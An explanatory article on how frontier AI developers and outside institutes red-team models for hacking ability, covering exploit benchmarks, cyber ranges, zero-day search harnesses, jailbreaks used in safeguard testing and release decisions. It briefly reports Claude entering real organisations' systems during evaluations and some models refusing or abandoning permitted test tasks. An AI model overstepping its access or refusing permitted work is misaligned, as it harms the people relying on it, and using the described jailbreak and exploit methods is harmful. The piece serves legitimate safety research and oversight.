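# Red teaming at frontier AI developers and release decisions for cyber-capable models

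## What does a red team at an AI developer do?

A red team attacks its own organisation's systems or models to find out what a real attacker could do. Frontier AI developers, including Anthropic (maker of Claude), OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind, test their own models this way, and government institutes and private firms run further tests from outside. The tests cover biology, chemistry and other fields, but in 2026 models' hacking ability began to change what the companies released. The New York Times (2026) reported in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* that Anthropic announced a new model, Mythos, in April but did not release it publicly because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world.

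### From networks to models

In ordinary computer security, a red team protects its employer. Its members try to break into the employer's network using the methods of a criminal or a foreign intelligence service, then report the weaknesses they find to the colleagues who defend it. *Inside the Anthropic ‘Red Team’ tasked with breaking its AI models* (Goldman, 2025) describes a team with a different purpose. Logan Graham, the head of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, said that his team protects the public from the company's own product by learning what a model can do before those abilities become dangerous.

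Red teaming a large language model requires a different method from red teaming a computer network. An engineer can list the machines on a network and the services each one runs, but nobody can list everything a model can do. Training produces abilities that nobody specified, and users keep finding ways to get more out of a model by wording requests better or connecting it to other software. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests models from all the leading companies, wrote in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that how fully testers can draw out a model's abilities is an open scientific question.

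*Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (Anthropic, 2023) described an early red-teaming effort, a six-month trial project on biological weapons. The company and outside specialists first worked out which information is dangerous, how someone would have to combine it and how accurate it would have to be. The specialists then spent more than 150 hours with the model, using a private interface without the public version's monitoring. Anthropic turned the specialists' knowledge into tests that it could score and, in time, automate and repeat on later models. Much of what is called red teaming now consists of such tests, and Goldman reported that the Frontier Red Team runs thousands of them.

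### Flaws, exploits and harnesses

An online shop that lets customers download an invoice by entering its number can illustrate the security terms. The shop's software checks that the customer has logged in, but not that the invoice belongs to that customer. This omission is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that an attacker could use. While the software's makers don't know about it, it is a zero-day. No patch (a correction to the code) exists, and every shop that runs the software is exposed. A short program that fetches other people's invoices is an exploit, working code that uses the vulnerability to gain access or control. If the invoices reveal the names of staff accounts, and another flaw lets a stranger reset a staff password, code that uses both flaws to take over the shop is an exploit chain.

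Once the software's makers learn of the flaw, they can write the missing check and release it as a patch. The flaw is then public and is called an N-day, and attackers can still use it against anyone who has not installed the patch. On its Frontier Red Team blog, Anthropic attributes a large fraction of the real-world harm in cybersecurity to N-days.

A language model by itself only produces text. To search the shop's software for flaws, it needs a harness (also called a scaffold), which is a program that gives the model tools, instructions and a budget of time or steps. Here the harness would hold a copy of the software, run the commands the model writes, return the results and stop when the budget runs out.

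The result of a test can depend on the harness. Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) describes an experiment with Carnegie Mellon University on simulated networks of about 50 computers. Claude could not carry an attack through such a network on its own. With Incalmo, a set of tools the researchers built for the purpose, Claude and other models followed simple instructions and reproduced an attack much like a known theft of personal data from a credit reporting agency. A finding that a model cannot do something therefore applies only to that model with the harness tested, and someone else may build a better harness.

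### Three jobs under one name

Developers and journalists use "red teaming" for three kinds of work. One is capability evaluation, which measures what a model can do at its best. Testers usually switch off or reduce the model's refusals, since a refusal would hide the ability they want to measure. In one Anthropic trial on weapons planning, for instance, some participants used a version of Claude that the company had made less likely to refuse harmful requests.

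In safeguard testing, testers leave the safeguards on and try to get harmful help anyway. Safeguards are measures that stop or detect harmful use, such as refusals a model has learned in training, classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers), account checks and monitoring. Testers call an input that gets past them a jailbreak. The New York Times watched four experts at the AI Security Institute ask a chatbot how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused, but after they used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, it gave them a list of materials and a recipe. The same team had recently needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot.

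The remaining job is to use a model to look for flaws in software that people use, and to report what it finds. Meserole (2026) told a US congressional subcommittee in *The AI Security Landscape* that Google's Big Sleep agent had found roughly 20 zero-days in widely used open-source software by the summer of 2025. Anthropic's team has looked for flaws in the Firefox browser with its maker, Mozilla. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page also links to a scanning service for open-source projects that opt in, and to a dashboard on coordinated disclosure. Coordinated disclosure means reporting a vulnerability privately to the maintainer and publishing it only after a patch or a deadline.

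Each of these jobs answers a different question, and their results are easily confused. A high score in a capability evaluation does not show whether a member of the public could get the same help, because the safeguards were off during the test. A jailbreak does little harm if the model has little knowledge of hacking. A real zero-day is good evidence that a model can find flaws, but a search that finds nothing is hard to interpret because nobody knows in advance how many flaws there were to find. The AI Security Institute uses "expert red teaming" for work on both abilities and safeguards, so the phrase alone does not show which of the two a tester examined.

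### The developers' own teams

Graham helped found Anthropic's Frontier Red Team in 2022, after two years advising the British prime minister. In his CV filed with Congress, Graham (2025) said the team had 15 researchers and dozens of outside contractors working on cybersecurity, biosecurity and models' ability to act on their own. The team's results help determine when Anthropic imposes stricter safeguards. The team also publicises its results, and Goldman found no similar group at another company with an explicit instruction to do so.

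The blog shows the range of the team's work. The team entered Claude in hacking competitions meant for people, where it often finished in the top quarter but behind the best human teams. In another study, the team tested models on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. Claude and GPT-5 found vulnerabilities worth a combined $4.6 million in contracts that thieves had exploited after the models' training data ended. Some of the work has little to do with attack. In one project, Claude ran a small shop in the office, but did not do it very well. The team has also worked with the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, on defending critical infrastructure.

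In March 2025 Anthropic presented this work as "strategic warning", a way for governments and the company to anticipate dangerous abilities. The evidence at the time was modest. Within a year, Claude had gone from solving under a quarter of a set of hacking exercises for high-school students to solving nearly all of them, and from about 5% to about a third on Cybench, a harder public set. Anthropic concluded that its models still fell short of substantially raising risks to national security. A month later, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) stated that even the company's most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as cybersecurity. Anthropic announced Mythos about a year after that. The warning had correctly identified the direction in which capabilities were moving, but the scores gave little indication of how soon the change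 would come.

OpenAI organises the work around that framework. It tracks three fields (biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself) and looks in each for a path to "severe harm", defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. For each path, it sets capability thresholds, High and Critical, and designs tests to detect when a model may have reached one. It separately judges whether the safeguards are good enough, and an internal Safety Advisory Group then makes a recommendation to the company's leaders. OpenAI's internal red teaming feeds into this process, and the company also consults outside experts. It publishes results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany its major launches.

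The other large developers have said less about who does this work. Google DeepMind runs its own safety evaluations, and Goldman says the red teams there and at OpenAI sit closer to technical security and research than Anthropic's does. Meta has published a Frontier AI Framework, from which OpenAI took some of its criteria for choosing which dangers to track. Microsoft told ITPro that testing helps it stay ahead of risks such as AI-driven cyber attacks (*Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*). Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that Meserole directs. Its members have agreed to share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying abilities.

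### The outside testers

The AI Security Institute has roughly 100 employees and £360 million in government funding. Rishi Sunak, who set it up as prime minister in 2023, told The New York Times that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". The institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access to Mythos for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic's announcement. It has no regulatory power, so it can only make requests of companies. As Eastern Eye noted, it neither approves nor bans models. Its researchers do not learn how the companies trained the models they test.

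Companies hand over models by voluntary agreement, often before release, and how early they do so greatly affects what testers can find. The institute's early account of its work set out three levels of effort. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and a report. Tests with manual work, such as developing new methods of attack, take another one to two weeks. A full examination by experts, perhaps with a study of how much the model helps human volunteers, can take several weeks. A developer that delivers a model shortly before launch has in effect chosen the lightest examination, whatever the agreement provides. British ministers have so far kept the system voluntary, but *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (eWeek, 2026) reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, would not rule out legislation.

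The American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is weaker. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until the government renamed it in 2026. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. In November 2026 the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two anonymous former officials said that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that officials might alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others thought that the center might gain standing and money from the connection. The White House had completed a voluntary framework for testing the hacking ability of American models in August, according to *US finalises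 voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026), but did not publish the text, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News).

Private firms do much of the remaining outside testing. Irregular worked with Anthropic, under its former name of Pattern Labs, on the cyber evaluations of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025, and it also tested OpenAI's GPT-5. Taxpayers fund the two government institutes, whereas developers pay contractors to test their models. Gray Swan, a company with a community of more than 23,000 volunteer and professional attackers, launched a public tracker of AI hazards in December 2026. Gray Swan (2026) stressed that it pays for these public evaluations itself and keeps full editorial control of them, unlike the private ones it conducts for AI companies. Readers should ask who paid for any outside test and who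 had editorial control of it.

### Employee, judge and publicist

Anthropic and OpenAI each pay the people who judge the company's models. A company racing its competitors may want to hear that its model is safe to sell. Anthropic also has a reason to want frightening results, because they make news and give the company a hearing in government. In *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)*, an advertisement for posts in 2026, Anthropic told applicants that their work would inform decisions at the top of the company and "contribute to demonstrations that shape policy discourse".

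In 2025 Anthropic's red team belonged to the policy division under Jack Clark, a co-founder, while the company's other safety and security teams answered to its technical leaders. Jen Weedon, who studies AI red teaming at Columbia University, told Goldman that such a position shapes a team's incentives and probably gives Anthropic leverage in Washington. Clark called the placement "very intentional" and said the work's main purpose was safety, though he also expected it to lead eventually to a far larger market for AI. In March 2026 Anthropic moved the team into a new Anthropic Institute, also under Clark, and put a different executive in charge of public policy. The institute began with around 30 people from three research teams, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*. The move put some distance between the testers and the company's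 lobbying, though the advertisement for the cyber posts still listed the team under Policy.

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has gone further and accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of using fear to win rules that would hurt rivals, which Amodei called "an outrageous lie". A charge about motives is hard to test, but the two pulls do not cancel out.

A company gains most from finding both that its model is dangerously capable and that its own safeguards are good enough, so readers should most want outside confirmation when it reports that combination.

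Anthropic's record is mixed. In February 2025 a controlled trial suggested that a forthcoming Claude model could help terrorists make biological weapons. The red team could not establish whether the model was safe, and Anthropic held back Claude 3.7 Sonnet for ten days, according to a TIME investigation summarised by Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site. Even a ten-day delay matters a little in this business. In July 2026 the team published Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, an account of tests in which Claude had got into the systems of real organisations. No outsider had forced the disclosure. Yet the company also wrote to Congress that such incidents were best understood as the result of misconfiguration, and later retreated from that letter. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, includes the episode in its collection of criticisms.

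David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in the autumn of 2026. He wrote that the company was sprinting from launch to launch without the care the work needs, as Mint reported in *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. According to Voice of Sikkim, in *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*, he had overseen the reports for 12 model releases and helped draft the Preparedness Framework, and he argued that stronger incentives for safety would have to come from outside the companies. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Robinson criticized the company's pace and culture, but in the published accounts he does not accuse it of suppressing a test result.

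Outside testers reduce the conflict but don't remove it. The AI Security Institute says one of the main advantages of independence is the freedom to choose which risks to test. But under voluntary agreements, the developer still decides whether and when to hand over a model and how much to tell the testers about it. Outside testers also compete with developers for the same few specialists. The institute pays staff below its senior leaders at most £145,000 a year (about $195,000), while Anthropic advertised $320,000 to $850,000 for its red team.

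## How do testers measure whether a model can hack?

Testers measure hacking ability with a series of increasingly realistic tests. The easiest are small puzzles with a known answer, and the hardest are searches for zero-days in software that people use every day. Testers keep adding harder tests because once every leading model scores near the maximum on a test, they can no longer use it to tell which model is more dangerous. By April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first version of Mythos, most public tests had reached that point, so the company relied on newer tests, many of which it ran itself.

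### Puzzles and known flaws

In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model attacks a small system that contains a deliberate weakness and tries to retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. The AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts its exercises into four levels of difficulty. No model could complete the expert exercises before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. By then, the easier levels no longer distinguished between models. Mythos Preview completed more than 85% of the apprentice exercises, but UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* reports that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored about the same. Mythos Preview also scored close to the maximum on Cybench, a public set of exercises. Claude had completed about a third of that set in early 2025.

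Some testers convert such results into human working time, a scale with no maximum. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, did this with ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex succeeded half the time on tasks that take an expert about three hours. Each model had a budget of two million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of tasks models could complete in its own narrow set was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* leaves open whether a faster one has begun.

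Puzzles test one skill at a time on targets designed to be solvable. *CyberGym* (2025) is more realistic because it uses 1,507 past vulnerabilities from 188 real software projects. The model receives the code and a description of the flaw, and must write an input that triggers the flaw. The input must crash the unpatched program but not the patched version.

The best model solved about 20% of the CyberGym tasks at first, and Opus 4.6 later solved 74%. The research organisation Epoch AI now considers the test nearly exhausted, even though scores remain below 100%. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that about 5% of the task descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw. The instructions also don't make clear that only the described flaw counts, so a model can crash the program in another way and get no credit. When any crash counts, leading models succeed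 more than 95% of the time.

### From a crash to an exploit

An attacker who can crash a program still needs several more steps to take control of it. Many serious vulnerabilities are mistakes in how a program handles memory, and at first they only let an attacker corrupt a few bytes. To build an exploit, the attacker has to turn that corruption into the ability to read chosen parts of memory, then to change them, and finally to make the program run the attacker's own code. Security researchers call the intermediate abilities primitives.

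Anthropic has an internal test that grades the severity of the crashes a model can cause in software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes running models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects. Testers graded the worst crash from each run, from tier 1 (a basic crash) to tier 5 (complete control over which instructions the program executes next). Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each reached tier 1 between 150 and 175 times and tier 2 about 100 times, but tier 3 only once. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2, a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and reached tier 5 on ten fully patched programs.

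Crashes roughly doubled, and complete takeovers rose from zero to ten in 7,000 runs. That success rate is low, but an attacker with enough money can also make 7,000 runs.

A second Anthropic test started from flaws that Opus 4.6 had already found in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times, a difference far too large to be luck. In another 29 cases, Mythos Preview got partial control of the processor. These exploits attacked the JavaScript engine outside the full browser, so the test left out some of the defences that protect a user.

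Both of these were Anthropic's own tests. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that no public exploit test was hard enough for Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced it. Academic researchers published two harder tests in May.

#### ExploitBench

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested nine models on 41 patched flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome and Edge. The model receives the vulnerable code and the patch that fixed it, so the benchmark tests whether it can exploit N-days. It has 300 turns, each with one round of thinking and one action. V8's normal defences stay on, including its sandbox, which confines a web page's data to one region of memory so that a flaw there does not expose the rest of the browser.

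Lee and Brumley divide exploitation into 16 capabilities in five tiers. Tier 1 is the highest and tier 5 the lowest, the reverse of Anthropic's order. A program checks each capability, so no person or model has to judge whether an exploit works. To test whether an exploit can read memory, for example, the program hides a random number there and checks whether the exploit returns it. The program runs three rounds, rearranging the memory between them, and gives credit only if the exploit works in all three.

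The table shows on how many of the 41 flaws some of the models reached each stage, counting the best of three runs.

| Model | Ran the vulnerable code | Triggered the flaw | Built primitives inside the sandbox | Got beyond the sandbox | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
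| Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every model could reach the vulnerable code, as expected, since the patch shows where it is. The models publicly available at the time mostly stopped at the sandbox. Running out of turns does not seem to explain this, since failed runs ended with very different numbers of turns left. In one case, Mythos Preview carried out a plan that Lee had privately discussed with another exploit developer and rejected as too complex to work reliably.

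An older test that counted triggering the flaw as success would have shown a smaller difference. Mythos Preview would have scored 37 and GPT-5.5 would have scored 27, instead of 18 and 0.

ExploitBench stopped being useful for comparing the best models after only about four months. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listed scores of 70% for Anthropic's Opus 5, 78.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 100% for Astra.

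Percentages from different tables are hard to compare. The public leaderboard scores a model by the average share of the 16 capabilities it demonstrates. *ExploitBench* (2026), a blog post on AppSec Adventures, reported that Mythos Preview averaged 9.90 and 9.55 out of 16 in the two versions of the test, or about 60%. OpenAI's comparison table gave the same model 74.2%, according to *GPT-5.6 vs Claude Mythos for Cybersecurity*, a blog post by the security company Penligent. This gap is larger than many of the differences between models, and may be due to a different way of combining repeated runs.

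#### ExploitGym

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes breadth over detail, with 898 tasks: 520 from ordinary programs, 185 from the V8 JavaScript engine and 193 from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. In each task, the model gets an input that triggers a flaw and must turn it into an exploit that reads a secret on a separate machine. It can read the secret only by running code with privileges it should not have. Another model then judges from the record of the attempt whether the exploit used the intended flaw.

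With a two-hour limit and the main defences switched off, Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 120, GPT-5.4 solved 54 and Opus 4.6 solved 15. The models differed most on the kernel tasks, of which GPT-5.5 solved 22, Mythos Preview solved 12 and no other model solved more than one. Although GPT-5.5 solved fewer tasks overall than Mythos Preview, it solved 29 that Mythos Preview failed.

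Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks, or 17% of the total. This understates its ability because some of the flaws cannot give an attacker control. The test's designers told Epoch AI that perhaps 60–70% of the tasks are solvable, which would mean Mythos Preview solved about a quarter of the solvable tasks.

ExploitGym still separated the leading models in September. OpenAI listed 42.4% for Astra, 30.4% for the latest Mythos model and 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran its own two models without a time limit, so the gap between these figures and Mythos Preview's 17% is not a reliable measure of progress.

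### Attacks on simulated networks

Besides exploiting a program, attackers who want to take over a company must explore the network, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and keep track of what they have learned. Testers measure whether a model can do this on a cyber range, a simulated network where it can try an attack safely.

AISI's main range, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first exploration to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts with up to 100 million tokens each. It completed 22 steps on average, and Opus 4.6 completed 16. Mythos Preview failed to complete another range, Cooling Tower, which imitates an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary computing part, so AISI did not conclude that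 the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

AISI later tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved later in its development. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the newer checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's partners received the newer checkpoint in April. AISI's first results therefore described an earlier model than the one people were using, and some of the public argument over whether GPT-5.5 had caught up came from comparing it with that earlier version.

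#### What ten attempts can show

Ten attempts are too few to show that the rise from 3 successes to 6 reflects a doubling of ability. If a model has a fixed chance of completing the range on each attempt, the best single estimate of that chance after 3 successes in 10 is 30%, but quite different values could have produced the same result.

A confidence interval gives the range of values that remain plausible. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the 95% interval runs from about 7% to 65%. If the model's true chance of success were 6.7%, it would get three or more successes in ten attempts only 2.5% of the time. If it were about 65%, the model would get three or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The same calculation for 6 successes in 10 gives about 26% to 88%, so the two intervals overlap from 26% to 65%.

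Intervals can overlap somewhat even when there is a real difference, so it helps to compare the results directly. If the two checkpoints were equally good and had nine successes between them in twenty attempts, luck alone would split the successes 6 to 3, or more unevenly, about 37% of the time. To distinguish a true rate of 30% from one of 60% with reasonable confidence, a tester would need about 40 attempts with each checkpoint, which is expensive when an attempt can use up to 100 million tokens. The average number of steps completed also helps because it counts progress made in failed attempts.

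What this means for a release decision depends on what the developer needs to know. Ten attempts each cannot settle whether the newer checkpoint is more dangerous than the older one. But a single success is enough to show that a model can take over this kind of network, and an attacker can try more than once. Even at a 7% chance per attempt, the bottom of the interval, ten independent attempts give about an even chance of at least one success. At 30% they give a 97% chance. (In a real network a failed attempt might alert the defenders, which would make the later ones harder.)

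Failures are much weaker evidence than successes. A model that fails all ten attempts could still have a true success rate of up to about 31%. A developer that waits for a statistically clear improvement before strengthening its safeguards will therefore often wait too long.

#### The missing defenders

The Last Ones has no security staff watching for intruders and lacks defensive tools that many companies use. The test does not penalize a model for actions that would set off an alarm. The model also starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would have to gain. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

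The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that AISI is building harder ranges with active defences. Long attacks are still better than short puzzles at separating models. On a set of long scenarios from the testing firm Irregular, Opus 4.8 succeeded in 16.6% of runs, Mythos Preview in 29.2% and its successor, Mythos 5, in 36.7%. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found a wide gap between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on those scenarios and smaller gaps on isolated tasks.

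### Searching real software for zero-days

The tests described so far all have known answers. A model may have read them during training, particularly if they concern famous flaws in open-source software. Anthropic therefore put much of its effort in April 2026 into finding zero-days, which are previously unknown flaws that the model cannot have read about. The search also helps the software's maintainers, who can fix the flaws it finds.

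Carlini and colleagues used a simple harness. They put a program and its source code in a container, a software environment with no connection to the internet or other systems. They then gave Mythos Preview a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to check. It ended each run by reporting a flaw, with steps to reproduce it, or by stating that there was none.

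Running the same search many times would mostly have found the same flaws, so the researchers had each copy of the model concentrate on a different file. They first had the model rank every file in the project from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants would get a 1, and one that processes data from the internet might get a 5. They then ran many copies in parallel, starting with the highest-ranked files.

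Another copy of Mythos Preview read each resulting report and judged whether the flaw was real and important. This removed real flaws that would affect almost nobody. Anthropic sent the most serious remaining reports to professional security reviewers and contacted the maintainers only after the reviewers had checked the reports.

The researchers mostly looked for memory errors, partly because a standard tool can detect these when the program runs, which makes it much easier to tell real flaws from false reports by the model. The results are therefore less informative about other kinds of mistake, such as the missing permission check in the online shop, for which no such automatic test exists.

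In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, the model found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine over the network. The whole search took a thousand runs, cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but the total is the fairer estimate of what such a search costs, because nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

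Anthropic said it had found thousands of other serious vulnerabilities. When it announced this, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws, so outsiders could examine very few of them. The company published cryptographic fingerprints of some of the withheld documents so readers can later check that it has not altered them. Until then, the main public evidence about the undisclosed flaws comes from contractors Anthropic hired to review 198 reports. Their severity ratings matched Claude's exactly in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%.

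If the 198 reports were a random sample, the margin of error on the 89% would be only about five percentage points. But Anthropic sends the most severe reports to reviewers first, so the rest may be less reliable. Anthropic estimated that the model had found more than a thousand additional critical flaws if reviewers agreed with the remaining reports at the same rate. The review also doesn't measure how many flaws the model missed.

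### Can smaller models find the same flaws?

AISLE, a security startup, disputed that Mythos Preview was exceptional at finding vulnerabilities. It claimed that some small open-weight models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had publicised. If so, anyone could already download a model with part of the ability that Anthropic was holding back.

Recognising a published flaw is easier than finding it among thousands of files, but other evidence suggests that earlier models were good at finding flaws. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, had reportedly used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview, which found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than the earlier tools. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 used a different flaw from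 the one in the task in 90 of its 210 successful attempts to get the secret, and Mythos Preview did so in 69 of 226.

The reply to AISLE is that finding a flaw differs from exploiting it. Opus 4.6 found the Firefox flaws but almost never managed to exploit them. Even Mythos Preview could not build a working exploit for one flaw it found, a memory error in a program that separates customers' virtual computers in the cloud.

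Epoch AI drew the same distinction when it combined about fifteen hacking tests, most of which measure exploitation, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (plausible range 3 to 13) and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5). Epoch AI found no comparable test of discovery on which models could still improve their scores. The number of serious vulnerabilities that 21 large organisations recorded rose sharply in April and May, but more spending could have produced much of the increase without a better model, because Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models to the search.

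AISLE's objection therefore weakens the claim of a leap in finding flaws but has little effect on the claim about exploits. The two abilities are connected, because a model that can build an exploit can prove that a suspected flaw is real. Epoch AI thinks this helps explain why users of Mythos Preview reported few false alarms.

### Why scores come out too low

A harness that raises one model's score can lower another's. Lee and Brumley tried a version of ExploitBench that sent models occasional advice, such as a reminder to submit their work before they ran out of turns. With the advice, GPT-5.5 built primitives inside the sandbox on 22 flaws instead of 13. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs ended in technical failures. Mythos Preview ran its own code on 16 flaws instead of 18, but it succeeded on 21 different flaws across the two versions.

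OpenAI's own programming tool, Codex CLI, made a smaller difference to GPT-5.5. With it, the model exploited one flaw to run its own code, which it had not managed with the standard harness, and the average cost of a run fell from $51 to $10. The lower cost may matter as much as the extra success to someone estimating what an attacker could afford.

Limits on time, tokens or turns also hold scores down, and they affect the strongest models most. In ExploitGym, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first half hour, while Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks when Wang and colleagues extended the limit from two hours to six. On AISI's range, Mythos Preview kept improving up to the full 100 million tokens. A fixed budget can therefore understate the gap between strong and weak models. OpenAI found that ExploitBench's limit of 300 turns had a similar effect. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a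 set of newer flaws rose from 5.5% to 11.5% when it ran into the limits less often.

Some models fail tasks because they stop trying. Opus 4.7 solved only 7 ExploitGym tasks, fewer than the older Opus 4.6, because it often concluded early that a flaw was impossible to exploit. GPT-5.4 refused to continue on 36 tasks, which counted as failures, even though the testers had arranged for OpenAI's outer filters to be off.

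### Why scores come out too high

Allowing repeated attempts raises a model's score. A model with a 30% chance of success in each run has a 66% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent runs. ExploitBench's table counts the best of three runs, while ExploitGym allows one. Either choice is reasonable, but the resulting percentages aren't directly comparable.

Remembered answers are harder to correct for. ExploitBench's random checks defeat an exploit that copies a memory address from a published example, and they rejected 429 submissions that contained fixed addresses. They cannot stop a model from remembering the method, and Lee and Brumley don't claim to have ruled out memorisation. Testing on recent flaws gives better protection. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company built a new set of 20 browser flaws because of this concern. Astra, which had a perfect score on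 the original test, scored 39% on the new one. Some of the new flaws may be impossible to exploit fully, so the drop can't be attributed to memorisation alone.

Anthropic took the same precaution when it updated its smart-contract test. Mythos Preview reproduced all 12 of the recent thefts in simulation, and it could not have done so by remembering them.

Undefended targets inflate scores more. Wang and colleagues reran the ExploitGym tasks that each model had solved, this time with standard defences on. Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45, and GPT-5.5's fell from 120 to 21. Mythos Preview's remaining 45 are more alarming than the original 157 because they got past protections that real computers use. ExploitBench keeps V8's defences on from the start, so its 18 successes are stronger evidence than 18 would be in ExploitGym's basic setting. Neither test shows that an exploit would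 work on a machine whose exact software version the attacker does not know, or that it would escape detection.

### Results from the developer

The developer is often the only organisation that can run an unreleased model at scale. Anthropic ran the Claude models on ExploitBench and gave the results and full records to Lee and Brumley, who verified them. Scoring was automatic, which left little room to interpret the results favourably. But the researchers published records only for the publicly available models, so other outsiders cannot inspect the most important attempts, which were made by models that are not publicly available.

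ExploitGym depends more on judgement. Its authors include employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, although the academic authors designed the test. Anthropic ran the Mythos Preview attempts and used only a Claude model to judge whether each exploit had used the intended flaw. When the researchers checked that judge against human experts on 58 cases, it made two mistakes, both times crediting an exploit that used an unrelated flaw. At that rate, perhaps five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes should not count, which would not change its rank.

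The accounts also disagree about the instructions. Cheng and colleagues write that all the models received identical prompts, but Wang and colleagues say that Mythos Preview had an additional file of instructions. An extra file is unlikely to explain Mythos Preview's tenfold lead over Opus 4.6, but it could matter more in the closer comparison with GPT-5.5.

AISI's tests are the best check on Anthropic's results because the institute built the ranges and ran the attempts itself. They support the claim that Mythos Preview was a substantial advance over Opus 4.6. But on The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 did as well as the first Mythos Preview checkpoint. Ten attempts were too few to show that the version Anthropic gave its partners was better than either.

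## How do testers judge whether the safeguards will hold?

In June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted. Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners who defend important software, while Claude Fable 5 was for general use. Fable 5 has extra safeguards that pass risky requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tests, and Mythos 5 does far better.

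A capability evaluation could not have justified treating the two differently, because they have the same abilities. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, said the company was releasing Fable 5 at that point because it had become more confident in its safeguards (Fortune, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public*, 2026). Once a model can do serious harm, its release depends largely on whether attackers can use that ability through the public product.

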